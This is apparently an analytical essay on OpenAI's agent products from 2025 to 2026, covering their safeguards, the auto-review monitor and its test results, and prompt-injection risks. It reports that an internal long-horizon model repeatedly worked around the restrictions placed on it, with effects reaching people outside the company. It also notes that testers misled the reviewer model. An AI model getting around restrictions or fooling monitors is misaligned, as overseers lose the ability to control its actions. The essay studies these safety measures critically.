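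More recent evidence is mixed, though much of it fits DeepMind's version of the claim. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes six years of predictable improvement with more computing power and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that progress since April 2024 has been about 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the doubling needed to count as an acceleration under its method. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent at least half a year's normal progress in two months, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The article attributes much of this jump to larger or better initial training, which would make the jump less of an exception to DeepMind's rule.

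But learning from a released product takes time. If models improve twice as fast, six months of experience with one model covers half as much of what comes next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that progress could accelerate inside AI companies before they deploy much of the result, so public use might reveal the acceleration late. Safeguards can also fall behind without a sudden jump in capability because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the gap between capability and control grows whenever capability improves faster.

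Gradual improvement on each step of a plan can also rapidly change the chance of finishing it. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice with AI help has a 70% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If better models raise the chance per step to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 35%. A company that watched only for completed projects would have had little warning of this change, which it could have seen coming by testing the individual steps.

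Smooth progress in AI capabilities is a good reason to measure them early and extrapolate, and much of that measurement can happen before release. It also supports the assumption that lessons from one model apply to the next. But even if progress were perfectly smooth, the harm from a biological attack would still be too great to bear or repair.

### Three accounts of the capability threshold

There are at least three ways to understand how OpenAI's rule for High models relates to iterative deployment.

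One account is that the rule contradicts the doctrine. It assumes that real use is essential for judging whether a system is safe, and that learning after release plays no important part in the decision to launch a High model. Altman's description of the doctrine supports the first assumption. In November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several companies' systems, he called the incidents learning experiences and said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his remarks from The New York Times in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). The second assumption is harder to defend, because OpenAI's case for ChatGPT agent relied on banning accounts and fixing jailbreaks after launch.

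Another account is that the threshold completes the doctrine by setting the point at which the developer should stop or slow down, as Mowshowitz wanted. This works only if models improve gradually enough for the developer to notice the threshold approaching, and if experience with weaker models improves the safeguards for stronger ones. OpenAI wrote that its monitors on o3 and other models provided such experience. This account also assumes that evidence from use can change where the threshold lies or what it requires. Otherwise, the threshold would be a separate rule that happened to apply to the same products.

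The remaining possibility is that each approach applies to a different class of harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* takes this view. For most risks, DeepMind's researchers recommend releasing a technology in stages, observing what goes wrong and then adding safeguards against it. They warn that premature restrictions can do more harm than good. For harms that would significantly damage humanity, they think a developer has to take precautions in advance, even though it will have less evidence about which precautions work. One of their examples is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to use theoretical analysis to rule out the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

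This account assumes that a developer can classify harms correctly in advance and that each harm will stay in its class. Mistaken grocery orders and biological weapons are easy to classify, but a weakness that exposes one person's inbox could expose millions. The account also assumes that the developer can apply two standards to one product. If the same agent can order groceries and explain virology, the precautions for virology may delay its other uses, unless the developer can first release a version without the dangerous capability.

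## What became of these safeguards after July 2025?

OpenAI's agents still ask before consequential actions, and users can still take over the browser. By late 2026, though, OpenAI had dropped or loosened most of the other limits it placed on ChatGPT agent, and had another AI model do some of the checking that users once did. But it extended its safeguards against catastrophic misuse to more models. It treated GPT-5 as having High biological capability three weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, and has since applied the same framework to models that are good at hacking.

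### What replaced ChatGPT agent

The agent in Atlas, OpenAI's October 2025 browser, could use any account the user was logged in to. To compensate, OpenAI set other limits, listed in *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. The agent couldn't run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or use other programs on the computer. Users could start it in a logged-out mode, and on some sensitive sites, such as banks, it paused to make sure they were watching.

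OpenAI moved away from that kind of supervision in April 2026. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team sets up once and then shares, for example to prepare a report every Friday. They run on OpenAI's servers, so they can work while everyone is away. A team can require its agent to ask permission before sensitive steps, such as sending an email or editing a spreadsheet, whereas OpenAI made that decision itself for Operator. OpenAI first released these agents as a research preview for organizations and later made them generally available.

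ChatGPT Work, which launched on 9 July 2026, brought the same approach to a much larger audience. It uses the technology behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work across a person's apps and files. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes. ChatGPT Work can continue for hours, and users can schedule tasks or set them to start when an event occurs.

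The rollout resembled that of ChatGPT agent a year earlier. In *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI promised Work to Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers that day and to Plus and Business customers within a few days. It also announced a desktop version for every plan, including the free one, but in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026), Willison found in late August that only people paying $20 a month or more could use it.

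OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT agent by about 14 August 2026, when it updated its help page to tell people that the agent was no longer available and direct them to Work. The product had lasted about 13 months. OpenAI had also begun winding down Atlas on the day it launched Work.

Two newer launches give agents still more independence or access. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots" to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Dots run on that model, and OpenAI describes them as always-on agents. On 15 October, OpenAI let Work operate the open tabs in a user's own Chrome browser.

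Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, reports that Work and Codex together passed ten million users within three weeks of the July launch. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has confirmed a plan to merge Work into ordinary ChatGPT by the end of 2026. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, and after the merger the choices OpenAI made for an optional agent would become the defaults for all of them.

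### The cloud browser opened in stages

Work's closest equivalent to Operator is its cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. At launch, it could do much less than Operator could in its first week. According to the launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it worked only on public pages. It could find a pair of shoes in stock at a nearby shop, for example, but it couldn't accept a password, sign in or pay for anything, and the task stopped if a site required one of these steps.

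OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August, less than seven weeks after Work launched, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reported the next day. When the agent reaches a supported login page, it pauses, and a separate model checks the request and its destination for signs of phishing, in which a fake page collects passwords. The user then gets a secure form, which sends the password directly to the remote browser without passing it through the agent's model.

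This is better than Operator's takeover mode in one respect, because users in that mode had to judge alone whether a login page was genuine. But after login the account is as exposed as it was in takeover mode, because the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it.

The feature worked unevenly at first. MacStories' reviewer couldn't get it to work in Safari on a Mac, and sometimes the agent asked for a takeover when the screen had frozen. On an iPhone, the reviewer signed in to one simple site without trouble and to another after solving several CAPTCHAs.

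Users also control which sites the cloud browser may visit. In the October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the company describes three settings:

- *Always ask*, the default, requires the user's permission for each new site.
- *Auto approve* has ChatGPT review the address and ask only if the site seems unsafe.
- *Always allow* permits every site. OpenAI advises against it.

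Even with permission to visit a site, ChatGPT should still ask in the chat before taking an action there that would be hard to reverse or would create a real commitment, such as a booking or a payment. This is useful because someone who lets an agent compare prices on Instacart may not want it to order eggs.

The order of these releases fits iterative deployment well. OpenAI began with pages where the agent could do little damage, and later let it use signed-in accounts. But it didn't publish what it learned in the first seven weeks, or explain what convinced it that sign-in was safe enough.

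The delay also limited only one of the ways the agent could reach private data. From the first day, Work could read connected inboxes and, on the desktop, click and type in the user's own programs.

Since the October update, Work can also act inside pages where the user is typically already signed in, as Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*. The ordinary chat mode can only read the tabs, but Work can send messages, fill out forms and download files. Atlas's agent had the same access to signed-in pages, but OpenAI didn't let it download anything.

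### Which limits survived?

The table compares ChatGPT agent at launch with the web version of Work in the second half of 2026.

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | ChatGPT Work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential actions in the browser | The agent asks first | The agent asks first |
| Passwords | The user takes over the browser | The user fills in a secure form or takes over |
| Visiting a new site | Allowed unless OpenAI has blocked it | The agent asks first by default |
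| Sensitive sites | Watch mode requires the user's presence | Tasks continue after the user leaves |
| Connected apps | Read-only | The agent can also act in them |
| Memory of earlier chats | Off | On |
| Internet access for code | Images and certain datasets only | Apparently open to all sites by default |

Watch mode seems to have disappeared along with ChatGPT agent. In June 2026 OpenAI still listed watch mode among ChatGPT agent's controls, but its instructions for the cloud browser don't mention it. Watch mode also conflicts with the cloud browser's design, because it stopped a task when the user left a sensitive page, and the cloud browser can keep working on a signed-in site after the user turns off their phone. OpenAI may still block the agent from some banks or have it stop there for other reasons, but that would be a different safeguard.

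Work keeps a record of the browser's past states, which Shlok found users can replay on the web and desktop. This is a partial substitute for watching the agent. It could help someone discover that the agent had emailed the wrong person, but it wouldn't help them stop the email, as watching might have.

Watch mode had weaknesses, so losing it isn't necessarily serious. But it could stop a task even when the model failed to recognize an action as dangerous, which confirmation prompts can't do.

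It is less clear what happened to proactive refusals of tasks such as bank transfers. For the cloud browser, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may restrict an action" and does not list which actions.

Work can send an email through a connected app without using a browser. According to SecPod, a security company, ChatGPT's permission settings for connected apps now range from "Always ask" to "Never ask". OpenAI warns that "Never ask" carries elevated risk because the agent can then act without a confirmation prompt.

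Memory and internet access matter mainly because a prompt injection might make the agent leak what it can access about the user. Work starts each task with a profile that ChatGPT builds from the user's past conversations, and it can search those conversations for more.

Willison found that code running in Work can reach the wider internet. Users can restrict it to a list of sites, but access appears to be unrestricted by default. Willison considered this access by far the most exciting feature of Work because the agent can download software and use it to interact with the rest of the web. The access also gives a hijacked agent an easy way to send data out, which OpenAI had tried to prevent by restricting ChatGPT agent's terminal.

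OpenAI has also used stricter designs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that once GPT-5 had read from a connected app, its browsing tool could load only saved copies of web pages, so an attacker's site would never receive a request containing the user's data. In 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which tightly limits ChatGPT's contact with certain outside systems, for organizations such as companies and schools. Both controls are more dependable than a monitor because they don't require a model to recognize an attack, but they also stop the agent from doing some useful work.

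By August 2026, OpenAI's main agent product no longer had watch mode or the limits on memory and network access, all of which OpenAI had said it might revisit. OpenAI didn't connect any of these changes to evidence from ChatGPT agent's users. In its July launch post, it credited Atlas's users with teaching it how agents can make browser-based work more useful, but that lesson was about the product rather than its safeguards.

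Better models are a likelier reason. Work launched with GPT-5.6, which was much harder to fool than the models of 2025. Greater resistance can justify relaxing a restriction, but about one in 25 hidden attacks still worked in OpenAI's main test, and a successful attack can now reach more of the user's data.

### Another model does the reviewing

OpenAI's main new safeguard for long tasks is auto-review, in which a second model approves or rejects actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. It appeared in Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explained that frequent approval requests had pushed users into unsafe habits. For example, a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

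Codex normally works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. To do something outside it, such as contact a website, Codex sends a request to the reviewer. The reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened record of the conversation and earlier steps, but not the agent's private reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It considers what the user asked for, the possible damage and a written security policy.

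If the reviewer refuses, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. Codex may not pursue the same result through a workaround. The system interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrated the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed a decision. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so a person would have been interrupted three times instead of 720.

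They also tested how well the reviewer made these decisions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved real requests that a user had also approved | 99.1% |
| Refused harmful actions by an overeager agent | 90.3% |
| Refused actions caused by prompt injection | 99.3% |

The last two tests used synthetic cases because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Recall was 99.3% for attacks that steal secrets, upload data or run an attacker's code. It fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

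These results look very good next to Anthropic's experiment, in which people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tests were different, but even if auto-review caught half as many harmful actions in real use as it did in testing, its catch rate would still be more than three times people's rejection rate in Anthropic's experiment.

Most of auto-review's refusals would probably be false alarms, as with Operator's injection monitor. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 0.9% of the rest, it would correctly refuse 90 out of 100,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 900. But these false alarms are less disruptive than the monitor's. The monitor interrupted the user every time, while Codex finds an acceptable alternative by itself after more than half of auto-review's refusals.

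Auto-review compares less favorably with people on everyday errands. The people in Yan's study stopped 60% of the actions they hadn't asked for, and users know things a reviewer may not, such as which pair of shoes they want. OpenAI built auto-review mainly to prevent serious or irreversible harm, and it approves some risky actions if the user clearly requested them. It is a poor substitute for asking the user whether an order is correct. OpenAI seems to agree, since the cloud browser still asks the user before payments. Codex still asks the user directly before it operates another program on their computer.

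Trębacz and colleagues acknowledged two other weaknesses in auto-review. Testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving bad commands. The reviewer also checks only actions that require permission, so an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without triggering a review. OpenAI therefore doesn't treat auto-review as a guarantee of security or as protection against a model that is hiding its intentions.

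OpenAI has documented auto-review in Codex thoroughly, and the reviewer's policy is public. It has documented Work much less. Willison's biggest unanswered question about Work was its safety, because it can read private data, encounter content that an attacker wrote, and send information out. OpenAI had not explained how Work resists prompt injection when it can do all three. Willison expected that Work used auto-review, but hadn't found confirmation.

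In the part of its launch post about controls for organizations, OpenAI wrote that auto-review checks important actions involving connected tools and APIs. It didn't specify whether the check also covers individual subscribers, clicks in the cloud browser or code with internet access. OpenAI published no results for Work, and its figures for Codex may be a poor guide to Work because they depend on a sandbox that keeps most actions away from the internet.

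### Why approving single actions wasn't enough

Even a perfect reviewer of single actions can miss a problem that develops over many of them. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend no more than $100 on shoes, and the agent places three orders for $45 each. Each order is below the limit, so the reviewer could approve all three, although they total $135.

OpenAI encountered a more serious version of this in 2026 with an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model began to act outside its limits while some employees were using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying until it found a way around. Some of its individual steps looked acceptable but led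 to results that nobody would have approved. In one case, the effects reached people outside the company before OpenAI could reverse them.

OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behavior, so the company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It had noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the agent's whole history of actions and can pause the session so the user can review what the agent has done and decide whether it should continue.

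To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it hadn't seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

OpenAI started with a small group of users, watched them closely, and corrected a problem before giving more people access. It argued that this supported iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

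This is the best-documented case of OpenAI learning about an agent's safety from its use. OpenAI based each change on something it had observed, and restored access only after a test. The test was small and used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new ones. The existing tests had been designed for models that work for shorter periods, so longer tests might have found the problem earlier. OpenAI now plans to run them.

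The users in this case were OpenAI's own employees. The company could watch them more closely than customers and end their access at once. The lesson is therefore better evidence for limited use before a public launch than for learning from the public. OpenAI published the lesson eleven days after releasing Work, which can also run for hours, but didn't say in either announcement whether Work had the new monitor.

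### The High label spreads

OpenAI extended its biological safeguards to more products while it was relaxing the limits on what its agents could do for users. On 7 August 2025, it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having High biological capability, explicitly following its decision on ChatGPT agent. It again lacked definitive evidence and called the classification precautionary.

A year later, OpenAI applied the High label for biology and chemistry to two models that almost anyone could use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers both models, which became available in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, when people on the free plan also got a new default model.

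OpenAI also published the threshold scores it uses to judge whether a model may have reached High, which it hadn't done for ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two models, met three of the four thresholds. On the fourth test, which involves correcting faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 44% against a threshold of 54%. ChatGPT agent would have missed the thresholds on both of the tests that allow a comparison. This makes ChatGPT agent's High rating look more cautious than it did in July 2025, while the 2026 ratings rest on stronger evidence.

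The models' own refusals did not improve across recent releases. On prompts about severe biological harm, GPT-5.4 responded safely 96.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 95.8%, and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol 95.4%. OpenAI measured this without its monitors, which still have to catch most of the unsafe responses. OpenAI has also added trusted access for vetted users, which it was still building when it launched ChatGPT agent.

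By 2026 OpenAI was rating its models High in cybersecurity as well. A model reaches that level if it removes an obstacle to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.6 Sol qualified, although OpenAI thought it was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out such attacks alone.

The framework's next and highest level is Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out Critical capability. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) identifies as its first model to reach that level.

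Astra's release shows that even a Critical rating doesn't prevent OpenAI from deploying a model widely. The company instead added stronger protections, which, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), included stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's tool use, and encryption of its saved copies to make them harder to steal. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra was powering its always-on agents.

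Cybersecurity ratings are especially important for agents because a model needs tools and internet access to attack a real system. An agent may be able to exploit a flaw that a chatbot could only explain. The internet access that makes Work convenient could therefore increase the harm from a jailbreak or a model that acts outside its limits.

### The government's part in GPT-5.6

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI no longer had sole control over the timing of its releases. The trade site Business Tech Navigator reported that the public launch of GPT-5.6 and Work on 9 July followed a "government greenlight". Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* gives a fuller account. OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

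The arrangement was officially voluntary. An executive order in June called for a framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. After that, a company would have taken a considerable risk by declining a government request.

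GPT-5.6 therefore reached a small group before the wider public, as it would have under iterative deployment. But the government asked for the small start and gave its approval before the expansion. OpenAI may also have learned from the early users, but it mentioned neither the government nor any such lesson when it announced Work.

In 2025, CAISI could test ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI alone decided when to launch it. A year later, the government's role had changed considerably, and Lawfare's analysis called the new arrangement a licensing system in practice.
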